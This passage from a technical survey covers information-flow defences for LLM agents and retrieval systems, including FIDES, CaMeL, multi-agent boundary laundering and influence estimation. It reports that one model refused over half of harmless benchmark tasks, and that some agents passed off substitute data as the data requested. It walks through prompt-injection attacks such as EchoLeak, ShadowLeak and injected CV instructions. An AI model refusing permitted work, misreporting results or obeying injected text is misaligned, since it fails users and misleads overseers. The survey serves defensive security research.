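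These figures describe a favourable case for the attacker, who knew the questions in advance. They provide little evidence of how often anyone poisons a real company's documents. The evidence on defences also has gaps. Liu and colleagues found that most evaluations use general question-answering datasets, and that few test attackers who adapt to the defence or ask follow-up questions.

### One answer from three documents

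Suppose an assistant answers a question using two internal reports and an email from an outside supplier to B and E.

| | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| First report | {A, B, C} | trusted |
| Second report | {B, C, D} | trusted |
| Supplier's email | {B, E} | untrusted |
| Answer | {B} | untrusted |

Under the join that Costa and colleagues use, combining the two reports leaves B and C as readers, and adding the email leaves only B. The email alone also makes the whole answer untrusted.

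If B asked the question, the assistant may show B the answer but may not post it in a channel that C reads, even though C could open both reports. If C had asked, a store that filters by permissions would have left out the email. The answer would then have been based on the two reports and labeled {B, C}, so C could have seen it.

A working permission filter ensures that the agent retrieves only passages the person asking may read, so that person may also see the answer. But the agent might send the answer to someone who isn't allowed to read those passages, so it has to keep the passages' labels after retrieval.

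Retrieving more passages makes over-tainting worse. One outside email among fifteen passages is enough to block a consequential action, even if the model didn't use it. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis* (2024) proposes keeping only the labels of passages that influenced the answer.

The join may be too lenient when harmless fragments together reveal something sensitive. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a model can make such inferences. If everyone may read each fragment, the join lets everyone read the answer too.

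### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail and files, by sending that employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the flaw as the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production AI system. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its retrieval step fetched the email along with internal material. Hidden instructions in the email caused Copilot to put sensitive details from its context into a web address in its reply. The employee's software requested that address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

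Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had to do nothing. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June and said it knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep external communications out of Copilot's context in some situations.

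Aim's researchers called the flaw an "LLM scope violation". The attacker had no access to the company's files but could influence a model that did. A permission filter would not have stopped the attack, because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the internal files. The violation occurred later, when the outsider's text led the assistant to send private data outside the company. Both of Costa and colleagues' rules forbid that, but a program can apply them only if it treats loading an image or a link as a sink.

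The check also has to run somewhere the agent's outgoing requests pass through. A related attack, ShadowLeak, used a crafted email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send inbox data to an attacker's website. The request came from the service's own servers, so monitoring in the user's browser or on their computer could miss it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### Filtering by the reader's permissions

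*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to restrict a search to what the user may read:

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | Each group searches only its own index | Shared documents need several copies, and the number of indexes grows quickly |
| Filtering in the query | The store keeps access data with each passage and applies it during the search | A change of policy affects every passage |
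| Filtering after the search | The program removes forbidden passages from the results | The store has already released them, so one failure exposes them to the model |

Arceo and Narsing tested permission checks on a single store holding 300 synthetic documents from three departments. When users asked for other departments' material, 98–100% of requests returned at least one forbidden passage without a permission filter, and none did with it. They also tried 90 prompts that used injection techniques to get at other departments' data. Without the filter, between 62% and 80% of these succeeded. The filter stopped all of them because it checks the user's identity and ignores the wording of the prompt.

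In a real deployment, the zeros depend on correct ownership data and on the agent having no way around the filter. A compromised client could call an unfiltered search, so Arceo and Narsing run both the search and the check on the server.

Filtering after the search also kept forbidden passages out, but fewer relevant ones reached the top five results as the store grew. All of them did with 100 passages in the store, 10% with 1,000, and 0.2% with 50,000. The search fetches a fixed number of candidates, and in a large shared store almost all of them belong to other people, so the filter leaves few or none. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can apply the permissions during the search.

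Filtering after a search can leak information even when it removes every forbidden result. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) discusses databases that search everyone's records and then redact the output. In earlier work, attackers used side effects of such searches to test whether a chosen value appeared in someone else's private data.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, keep vectors, text and access rules in one PostgreSQL database, so that a single query can search the documents and enforce the access rules, and a document and its vector change together. In their simulation, a design that filtered results in application code leaked on 2 of 1,000 queries, while the single database leaked on none. They modelled the leaks on typical programming mistakes and did not test a commercial vector database, so the result shows that such mistakes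 can cause leaks but not how common the mistakes are.

A permission filter's defaults also matter. Before November 2025, preview versions of Azure's filter returned every document if an application used a valid service key but didn't identify the user. Microsoft changed this so that such queries return only public documents. If the service can't check permissions, it now returns an error instead of a partial list.

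Checking the answer for copied text is a poor substitute for any of these filters. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a guard stopped the model from copying any 20-token stretch of a protected document, but an attacker who could ask three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts because the model reworded them.

### Using a passage's origin

To prevent poisoning, the store has to record where each passage came from and use that record. A permission filter doesn't stop poisoning, because the reader may be allowed to open the poisoned document.

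The strictest option is to leave out untrusted passages. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) suggested giving each item an integrity label and letting the user restrict the system to items with acceptable labels. It named mislabelled data as an open problem.

A milder option is to keep the source attached, so that the model receives "the supplier says the price has changed" instead of "the price has changed". Spencer compared several memory systems on 14 questions with planted claims, asking each question three times. A system that stored outsiders' claims as claims never repeated a planted one as fact, and neither did a plain transcript that preserved who said what. Systems that kept only bare facts failed on some questions. Spencer did not test attacks adapted to the defence, and the model could still ignore the source.

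Ranking by origin lies between these two. Karunanidhi tested a memory system that scores each passage roughly as

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust,

with smaller terms for factors such as age. Trust is 0 for untrusted passages and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If all else is equal, an untrusted passage outranks a trusted one when its advantage in similarity exceeds 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ. The false exchanges had an advantage of about 0.32.

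| | Original weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity weight, wₛ | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Trust weight, wₜ | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Advantage an untrusted passage needs | 0.175 | 0.544 |
| Correct answers under attack | 31.7% | 47.5% |

The system got 30% right without any ranking by origin, so the original weights made no measurable difference. The adjusted weights helped only because they excluded almost all untrusted passages. In a store with hundreds of passages on related topics, some trusted passage is nearly always similar enough to the query to outrank the untrusted ones.

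The adjusted weights work well when nobody needs the untrusted material. In a version of the test where about a fifth of the store was harmless untrusted text that no question depended on, they raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. Karunanidhi then removed the attack and marked the passages that contained the answers as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 86% to 4%, because the system retrieved none of the needed passages for any of the 120 questions. The model usually replied that it didn't know, which is safer than a wrong answer but no more useful. An assistant that answers questions about customers' emails would have much the same problem, since outsiders wrote most of what it needs.

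Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of this formula both resists a capable attacker and keeps necessary evidence. The paper proposes capping the share of retrieved text that may come from untrusted sources, but does not build or test one. Even if the cap worked, a single untrusted passage allowed under it would still make the answer untrusted.

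## Carrying labels through the context window

Text that a model writes after reading a labelled email or passage needs a label too. Any token in the context may have influenced that text, so the safe rule is to give it the join of all the labels in the context.

### One label for the whole conversation

Costa and colleagues apply this rule in a basic planner that keeps the conversation and a single label for it. If Lₖ is the label after k messages and ℓₖ₊₁ is the label of the next message, then

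Lₖ₊₁ = Lₖ ⊕ ℓₖ₊₁.

Each model response takes the current label. If the response is a tool call, every argument takes that label as well.

In a slightly longer version of the email example, the integrity labels would look like this:

| New message | Its own label | Label of the context | Consequential calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary to go to the manager | trusted | trusted | allowed |
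| The email tool returns a colleague's message | trusted | trusted | allowed |
| The email tool returns an outsider's message | untrusted | untrusted | blocked |
| The model drafts the summary | untrusted | untrusted | blocked |
| The user asks the assistant to delete an old newsletter | trusted | untrusted | blocked |

The user's last request is trusted and has nothing to do with the outsider. But the model's next call could follow from either the request or the outsider's email, and the program can't tell which. Since a join never lowers a label, for the rest of the conversation the assistant can't send, delete or pay, even if the outsider's email was harmless.

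*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced the FIDES rules on an ordinary GPT-4o agent that also had a simpler built-in defence. When nobody attacked it, the agent completed 33.2% of its tasks under the FIDES rules and 62.5% under a policy based on data provenance. Attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time under the FIDES rules and 0.9% under the provenance policy, so the stricter FIDES rules added little security in this test.

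Instead of estimating which messages influenced a response, FIDES itself keeps untrusted text out of the planner's context.

### Marks that the model can see

An older defence puts the mark in the text, for the model to read. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this: put special symbols around a document, replace every space in it with an unusual character, or encode the whole text in a format such as base64. The system message explains the marking and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. In a summarisation test, replacing the spaces cut the attack success rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo from about 50% to 3.1%, though the injections were simple ones that asked the model to reply with a particular keyword. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt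 Injections* (2025) found that a similar method worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected phrases. Spotlighting still relies on the model to ignore the injection, so the marks only make an attack less likely to succeed. A label kept outside the model lets the program refuse a call even when the model has followed the injection.

### Storing untrusted text in variables

FIDES, published in May 2025, lets the planner pass untrusted text from one tool to another without reading it. Suppose the email tool returns a message whose sender address is trusted and whose body is untrusted:

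1. The program compares each field's label with the label of the context.
2. The address would not raise the context's label, so the program shows it to the planner.
3. The body would raise it, so the program stores the body and its label in its own memory. The planner sees only a variable name, such as `#email_0.body#`.
4. The planner requests a call that sends `#email_0.body#` to the manager.
5. The program replaces the name with the stored text, gives that argument the stored label, and checks the call against the policy.

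The context stays trusted. In the call, the decision to send and the manager's address are trusted, while the message is untrusted. An integrity rule that joins these labels would still block the call, so FIDES allows finer rules that require a trusted decision and recipient but permit an untrusted message. The confidentiality rule can still check whether the manager may read the message.

The technique of hiding tool results in variables comes from Willison's 2023 dual LLM pattern. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues changed it to hide only data that would raise the context's label, so the planner can still use trusted details such as dates and authenticated addresses. If the context is already untrusted, hiding more untrusted text would gain nothing, so FIDES shows it to the planner.

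### Reading a variable

The planner can forward an email without reading it, but a model has to read the email to summarise it. FIDES therefore gives the planner access to a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and returns an answer. The planner supplies a question and the names of variables. The program sends the question and the variables' contents to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable. The answer's label is the join of the context's label and the labels of all the variables used.

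An injection can still take over the quarantined model. An email might contain an instruction to return an empty summary, which the manager would then receive. But the quarantined model can't call a tool, and the planner doesn't receive its answer, so the injection can't add a step to the plan.

Sometimes the planner can't choose its next step without seeing the text. If a user asks the assistant to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, the planner needs to see those tasks. FIDES has an inspect tool that puts a variable's contents into the context, and the context takes on the variable's label. If the to-do list is untrusted, the planner can read the tasks but can't carry out any that require a consequential action unless a person approves.

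### Yes-or-no answers

A planner often needs much less than the full text. It may only need to know whether an email asks for a meeting to decide whether to open a calendar. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer through constrained decoding, which lets the model produce only tokens that fit a given format.

Costa and colleagues add the format to the label. A label becomes a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the usual security label and μ is the type of output. The types form their own order, according to how much information they can carry:

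yes/no → choice from a fixed list → free text.

Two pairs join part by part, so combining an untrusted yes/no answer with untrusted free text gives untrusted free text. A policy can then allow a consequential action after an untrusted yes/no answer enters the planner's context, but block it after untrusted free text does.

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit. A choice between scheduling a meeting, forwarding the email and sending an out-of-office reply carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. Neither is enough for an attacker to write new instructions to the planner.

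The attacker may still control the answer, and if "yes" leads to a payment, one bit is enough to do harm. The limit also applies to each answer separately, so a planner that asks ten yes/no questions about the same email may receive ten bits from the email's author. The type label measures how much an attacker can communicate, so the policy's author still has to consider what each answer can trigger.

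### Three requests

Costa and colleagues compare planners on three requests, each about the top three emails in the user's mailbox. They judge a tool call safe if the planner's model generated it from trusted inputs.

Suppose the task is to forward the emails to someone as a Slack message. The basic planner reads the emails and then calls the messaging tool from an untrusted context, so the call fails the test. A planner with variables receives only the variable name `#read_emails_0#` and passes it to the messaging tool. The call is safe because the planner never sees the emails.

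Suppose an agent has to summarise some emails and send the summary. Variables alone are not enough for this, because if the planner inspects the emails to summarise them, it taints its context before it can send anything. Instead, the planner can have a quarantined model write the summary, then send the variable that contains it without inspecting it.

**Create a calendar event if one of the emails asks for a meeting.** Here the planner's decision to act depends on what the emails contain. It loads them into a variable, uses the quarantined model to check for a meeting request, and inspects the yes/no answer. If the answer is yes, it uses the quarantined model to extract the event details and passes them to the calendar tool, still in a variable. Strictly, this call fails the test because the context now contains an untrusted answer, but a policy that accepts yes/no answers would allow it.

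| Request | Basic planner | Variables only | With a quarantined model | With yes/no answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |
| Summarise and send | unsafe | unsafe if the planner reads the emails | safe | safe |
| Create a meeting if asked | unsafe | unsafe if the planner reads the emails | can't decide whether to act | safe under a relaxed policy |

The first two requests are data independent, which means that one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response work whatever the emails contain. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that complete a request when the stored data is d, the request is data independent when

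⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅,

with the intersection taken over every possible d. The meeting request is data dependent. With a meeting request in the mailbox, the right sequence includes a call to the calendar tool, and without one it doesn't, so no single sequence covers both cases.

### CaMeL: a plan written in advance

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, also separates a planner from a quarantined model, but its planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the plan as code in a restricted form of Python. For the email example, it could look like this:

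```
emails = search_emails("project")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email("manager@example.com", summary)
```

The planner writes this program from the user's request and the tool descriptions. An ordinary software interpreter then runs it line by line and calls the tools. The emails and the summary exist only as values inside the interpreter, so an injected instruction can't add a fourth line to the program.

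An injection can still change what a plan's existing tool calls send. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan that reads Alice's private notes and an email from an attacker, asks the quarantined model for a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the attacker. An injection in the email makes the quarantined model quote the notes in its reply, so the notes leak even though every tool call was part of the plan.

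CaMeL guards against this with capabilities, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes as tags on each value. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, they record the value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a Python policy function that checks the arguments and their capabilities, then allows the call or denies it with a reason. In Alice's case, the reply depends on her notes, which the attacker may not read, so the interpreter blocks it. It would also block a harmless reply from the same plan, because the tags record that the quarantined model received the notes, whether or not it used them. Over-tainting therefore persists in CaMeL, but it is limited to values that depend on a source instead of spreading to the whole conversation.

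A plan can contain branches, such as an `if` statement that creates an event when the quarantined model finds a meeting request. Untrusted data can then determine which branch runs but can't add new ones. Branches also bring back the implicit flows that Denning described. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some of them. If an untrusted condition prevents an assignment from running, the variable may keep its trusted label even though its value now depends on that condition. Denning and Denning's two-line program has the same structure.

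| | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| When the planner chooses the steps | One at a time, as results arrive | All at once, before any tool runs |
| What the planner sees of tool results | Trusted fields, and any variable it inspects | Nothing |
| What carries a label | The context and each variable | Each value in the program |
| When the next step depends on untrusted text | The planner can read the text and taint its context | The plan must already contain a branch for it |

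A FIDES planner can read the to-do list and work out what to do, but this makes its context untrusted. A CaMeL planner would have to anticipate every kind of task that might be on the list. It also has to write code that processes tool results it has never seen, so someone must document the format of each tool's output beforehand. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions for every tool in their tests, which they consider a modest, one-time job.

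Software can check an advance plan before the agent carries it out. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT turns a plan into a finite-state machine, a map of the steps the program can take, and tests it against rules such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". In one sample plan, the quarantined model extracts Bob's address from the messages in a channel. CaMeLoT gives a quarantined model's output its lowest level of trust, so under such a rule it can reject the plan before any of the plan's tool or model calls run. The planner then receives an explanation and can try again. CaMeLoT also rejects some safe plans, because its treatment of loops allows for runs that could never occur.

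### AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that measures whether an agent does its job and whether attackers can hijack it. *AgentDojo* simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, a calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a bank; and a travel agency. The settings contain 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. Each setting also has injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as getting the agent to send money to the attacker's account.

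The benchmark pairs each user task with every injection task in the same setting. It hides the attacker's text in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The first version had 629 pairs. *SPA* (2026) gives 949 for version 1.2.2, including 560 in the workspace setting.

Ordinary code checks whether the user's task and the attacker's task succeeded. It compares the simulated mailbox, calendar or bank account before and after the run and, where necessary, examines the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

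### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran their 2025 tests with GPT-4o and averaged the results over five runs. Their attacks assumed an adversary who knew which tools the agent had. AgentDojo's data has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any injection task in the benchmark used it. For example, if one attack used the body of an email, they marked all email bodies as untrusted.

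After cases that the benchmark had misjudged were corrected, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner without policy checks and none succeeded with them. FIDES also allowed none with checks, but it allowed 21 without them because its planner could still inspect a hidden email and follow its instructions.

The zeros show that the enforcement works when the labels are right. They provide no evidence that a developer would label a real mailbox correctly, because the researchers used the attacks themselves to decide which fields to distrust. The integrity rule they tested also did not check the labels of the arguments, only whether the planner had decided on the call in a trusted context. It would let the planner send a message to an address that the quarantined model had taken from an untrusted email.

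The next table shows the percentage of user tasks that each planner completed when nobody attacked it:

| Setting | Basic, no checks (GPT-4o) | Basic with checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES with checks (GPT-4o) | Basic with checks (o1) | FIDES with checks (o1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
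| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

With GPT-4o, the basic planner completed about half as many tasks in the workspace setting when the checks were applied, and less than a quarter as many in Slack. FIDES recovered some of the lost tasks in every setting except travel.

Many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context as long as no private data reaches the wrong reader, and in these tasks none does. The policy checks therefore barely affected the basic planner, and FIDES had little over-tainting to remove. FIDES still required GPT-4o to work with variables, which it often did badly. For example, GPT-4o confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have.

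OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled variables better. It raised FIDES's completion rate in travel from 41% to 68%, close to the basic planner's 75%. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES's lead over the basic planner with checks grew from 8 percentage points with GPT-4o to 16 with o1.

The tasks themselves limit how much a better model can improve FIDES's results. Costa and colleagues sorted all 97 tasks by hand and found that about 95% of workspace tasks and 90% of travel tasks are data independent when the planner can use a quarantined model, but only 56% of banking tasks and 57% of Slack tasks are. FIDES with o1 almost reached these shares in banking and Slack but fell well short of them in workspace and travel. Many of the banking tasks that are not data independent require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

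The match isn't exact, because planners sometimes complete a data-dependent task by guessing. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if a transaction looks suspicious. The planner could see the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but not the descriptions. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the descriptions, so the context stayed trusted and the policy allowed the change.

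### Later planners and newer models

In February 2026, a Microsoft team that included several of FIDES's designers repeated the comparison in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues). They used the same policies and counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed without any call that would have needed human approval. They also tested Prudentia, a new planner that runs on top of FIDES.

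| Model | Basic with checks | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

The basic planner gained only five points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, because a stronger model can't help much when the first untrusted email blocks everything that follows. FIDES gained about seven points and Prudentia thirty. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed about as many tasks as the 72.3% completed by a basic agent whose user approved every action.

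FIDES hides data from its planner in variables but doesn't give it the policies, so the planner may inspect a variable without any warning that this will stop it from sending a message later. Prudentia gives its planner the context's label and the rule for each tool. Before inspecting a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse the data.

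In one run, a user asked for descriptions of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. Prudentia determined that neither part required a consequential action, so it inspected the untrusted text freely. This made its context untrusted, but the policy would not block anything the planner still had to do.

This extra planning uses more tokens. On workspace tasks with GPT-4o, the basic planner with checks averaged about 4,300 input tokens per task, FIDES 8,600 and Prudentia 22,400. The average cost per task was 1.0 US cents for the basic planner, 1.7 for FIDES and 3.9 for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce these costs.

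They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. The program showed the planner a page's buttons and text boxes but replaced posts and comments with variables. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on model and website, but never diverted Prudentia. On simulated Reddit pages, o3-mini's completion rate rose from 25% to 58%, because the injected text no longer distracted it. However, the user's tasks were easy for this design because each was to post a comment or upvote a post, which doesn't require the planner to read what other people have written.

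*ToolFence* (2026) re-ran CaMeL on AgentDojo and found it much slower than defences that only filter the input or change the prompt.

### When one agent instructs another

Many systems now divide work among several agents. A coordinating agent receives the user's request and calls specialised agents as it would call tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that running CaMeL in every agent does not protect such a system.

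In one demonstration, a user asked the coordinator to send a colleague a Slack summary of job applicants' details. The coordinator got the data from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise it, and passed the summary to a notification agent. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the same data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent followed their original plans because neither planner saw the planted text.

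The attack succeeded at the next handover. The coordinator's plan pasted the summary into a sentence telling the notification agent what to send. The notification agent treated that sentence as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction as trusted text and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents an instruction in ordinary language, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which the planner can only pass along by name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and each variable keeps its label when it moves to the next agent.

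To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and added a coordinator that received each user's full request. They ran five models on the benchmark's tools with and without CaMeL. They gave CaMeL no policies about who may receive data, so the results reflect only the fixed plans and, in multi-CaMeL, the separation of instructions from data.

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
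|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Its completion rates in the table cover only the 45 tasks it didn't refuse.

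Running CaMeL in each agent cut the average attack success rate across the five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every attack that still succeeded used boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped those too. The fixed plans reduced task completion less for the stronger models. GPT-4.1 failed about half of the tasks it had previously completed, while GPT-5.5 failed about a sixth.

But GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test adding CaMeL lost those tasks without measurably improving security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the absence of successful attacks as immunity, since AgentDojo's attacks don't adapt to the model. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which attackers did adapt, and they succeeded at least occasionally against every model.

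Most of the lost tasks failed because a planner had committed to its steps too early. A CaMeL agent can take only the paths already in its plan, so it can't add a search when it finds it needs one, as an ordinary agent can. In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, some agents couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The coordinator had written its plan before the data arrived, and it used the substitute as if it were the data requested.

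Multi-CaMeL assumes that the agents form a tree, with each taking instructions from a single parent, and that every call starts with a fresh context. It would need further rules for agents that exchange messages as equals, share a store, or keep their conversation between calls. In the last case, text derived from an earlier caller's untrusted data could reach the planner as part of its own history.

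## Estimating which inputs influenced an output

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), programs fall back on the conservative join because label propagation through language models is still an open problem. The alternative is to estimate which inputs affected the output and keep only their labels.

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to find a project deadline and put it in a shared calendar. The search returns a colleague's message that gives the date and an outsider's message that mentions the project. Joining their labels makes the date untrusted, so the integrity rule blocks the calendar entry. If the model needed only the colleague's message, the date could have stayed trusted. But the program has no direct record of which message the model relied on, so it needs a test to estimate this.

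### Writing the answer again from fewer documents

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, introduced a method with four steps:

1. The model answers the question from all the retrieved documents.
2. The program removes the documents with more restrictive labels and measures how likely the model now finds the same answer.
3. If the answer is still about as likely, the program discards it and has the model write a new one from the remaining documents.
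4. The new answer takes the join of the remaining documents' labels.

The second step uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. If the model gives the answer's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

The program may remove documents if doing so raises the perplexity by no more than a tolerance the developer sets. In the calendar example, the date is about as likely without the outsider's message. The model therefore rewrites its answer from the colleague's message alone, and the new answer is trusted.

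Rewriting the answer without the inputs judged irrelevant keeps the label correct even when the estimate is wrong. If the program wrongly classifies the outsider's message as irrelevant, the new answer may be incomplete, but the model wrote it without that message in its context. An attacker can still make the method less useful by adding distracting text that keeps the program from finding a more permissive label.

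Testing every combination of documents would take too many model calls, so the program tests each possible label instead, keeping all the documents that the label permits. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, this adds one test and one rewrite. Larger sets of labels require more calls, and in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of documents.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two Llama-2 models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. In one test, each question came with 14 documents about fictional people, and each document had its own label. This gave 16,384 possible combinations of labels, and some questions had more than one sufficient combination. The method found exactly the right ones for 86% of questions with either model. When the researchers asked the model which documents had mattered, it was right for 2% of questions with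 the smaller model and 13% with the larger.

News articles were harder. In 647 of 3,465 questions, a reliable article was enough without the unreliable one. The smaller model recovered the better label in 57% of these cases and the larger one in 39%. When the models relaxed a label, the smaller one left out a necessary article 23% of the time and the larger one 19%.

In a third test, Siddiqui and colleagues used 40 short agent conversations to measure how such a mistake affects the answer. They compared each answer with the expected one using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. Removing an unnecessary untrusted document barely changed the score. Where the answer depended on the untrusted document, removing it lowered the score by 0.34 with the smaller model and 0.31 with the larger.

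The method also lets a trusted person endorse information by repeating it. If a public forum suggests a command and the university's IT administrator confirms it, the model can write the answer from the administrator's message alone.

### RTBAS: hiding parts of the conversation

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, February 2025) extended this approach to agents that call tools. Before each model response, a dependency screener predicts which parts of the conversation the next step needs. The program joins the labels of those parts and hides anything with a more restrictive label. The model then chooses its next tool call using only what is left. If the joined label breaks the policy for that tool, the program asks the user to confirm the call.

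For the calendar request, a good screener selects the user's message and the colleague's email. The program then hides the outsider's email from the model and allows the call. If the screener also selects the outsider's email, the model can read it, but the email's untrusted label carries over to the call, which then needs confirmation. An injection that tricks the screener into selecting the outsider's email therefore doesn't avoid the confirmation step.

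Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first is a language model that reads the conversation, divided into numbered regions, and lists the regions the next step depends on.

The second uses attention weights, the numbers that control how much each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. The agent's model, GPT-4o, drafts a response. GPT-4o doesn't expose its attention weights, so a smaller open model, Phi-3-Mini, processes the conversation and the draft. The program uses the smaller model's attention weights and gradients to estimate how much harder each word of the draft would be to predict if a given input token were missing. A small neural network, developed with 40 labelled AgentDojo cases, uses these scores to classify each region of the input as having influenced the draft or not. It was right 81% of the time on test data.

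On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, both screeners stopped every attack that violated the policy. The tracking missed one case because the possible injection was in text labelled as the user's own writing. The researchers rejected every call that needed confirmation, so the agent had to finish its tasks without them. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. In the Slack setting, the agent completed only 22% and 33% of tasks, respectively, because many require it to read an untrusted web page and act on it.

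A second test covered accidental leaks in 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks. The program was supposed to ask the user before sending private data to a tool, and only then:

| | Unnecessary requests for confirmation | Necessary requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data | 0 | 19 |
| Confirm every call | 11 | 0 |
| Language-model screener | 3 | 4 |
| Attention screener | 6 | 4 |

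After a missed request here, the agent might try to book a flight without the user's card number. This doesn't cause a leak, because the program has hidden the data.

Screening roughly doubles running time and cost. An average AgentDojo banking task took 4.4 seconds and cost 1.5 US cents without a defence, compared with 9.7 seconds and 3.2 cents with the language-model screener, and 8.7 seconds and 2.8 cents with the attention screener.

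### Geometric Information Flow

Influence is a matter of degree, but a screener decides only whether a passage matters. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents Geometric Information Flow, a method developed at Columbia University for measuring influence.

A language model first turns each input token into a list of numbers, its embedding. GIF calculates how much tiny changes to a passage's embeddings would shift the model's probabilities for the next token. If the probabilities would hardly shift, the passage has little influence on that token.

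In one example, a hiring agent has to reject anyone with less than five years of professional Python and machine-learning experience. An applicant with two years of JavaScript experience hides an instruction in their CV, and the agent recommends hiring them at the salary given in the instruction. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the injected text, 27 to the hiring criteria and 16 to everything else.

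Formally, let U be a small random change to the passage's embeddings, drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ, and let Y be the next token. The quantity of interest is the mutual information I(U; Y), or how much the token reveals about the change. Calculating it exactly would mean averaging the model's output over all possible changes. Štorek and colleagues therefore use a simpler formula that matches the model's behaviour when the changes are small:

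GIF = ½ Σ log(1 + τsᵢ).

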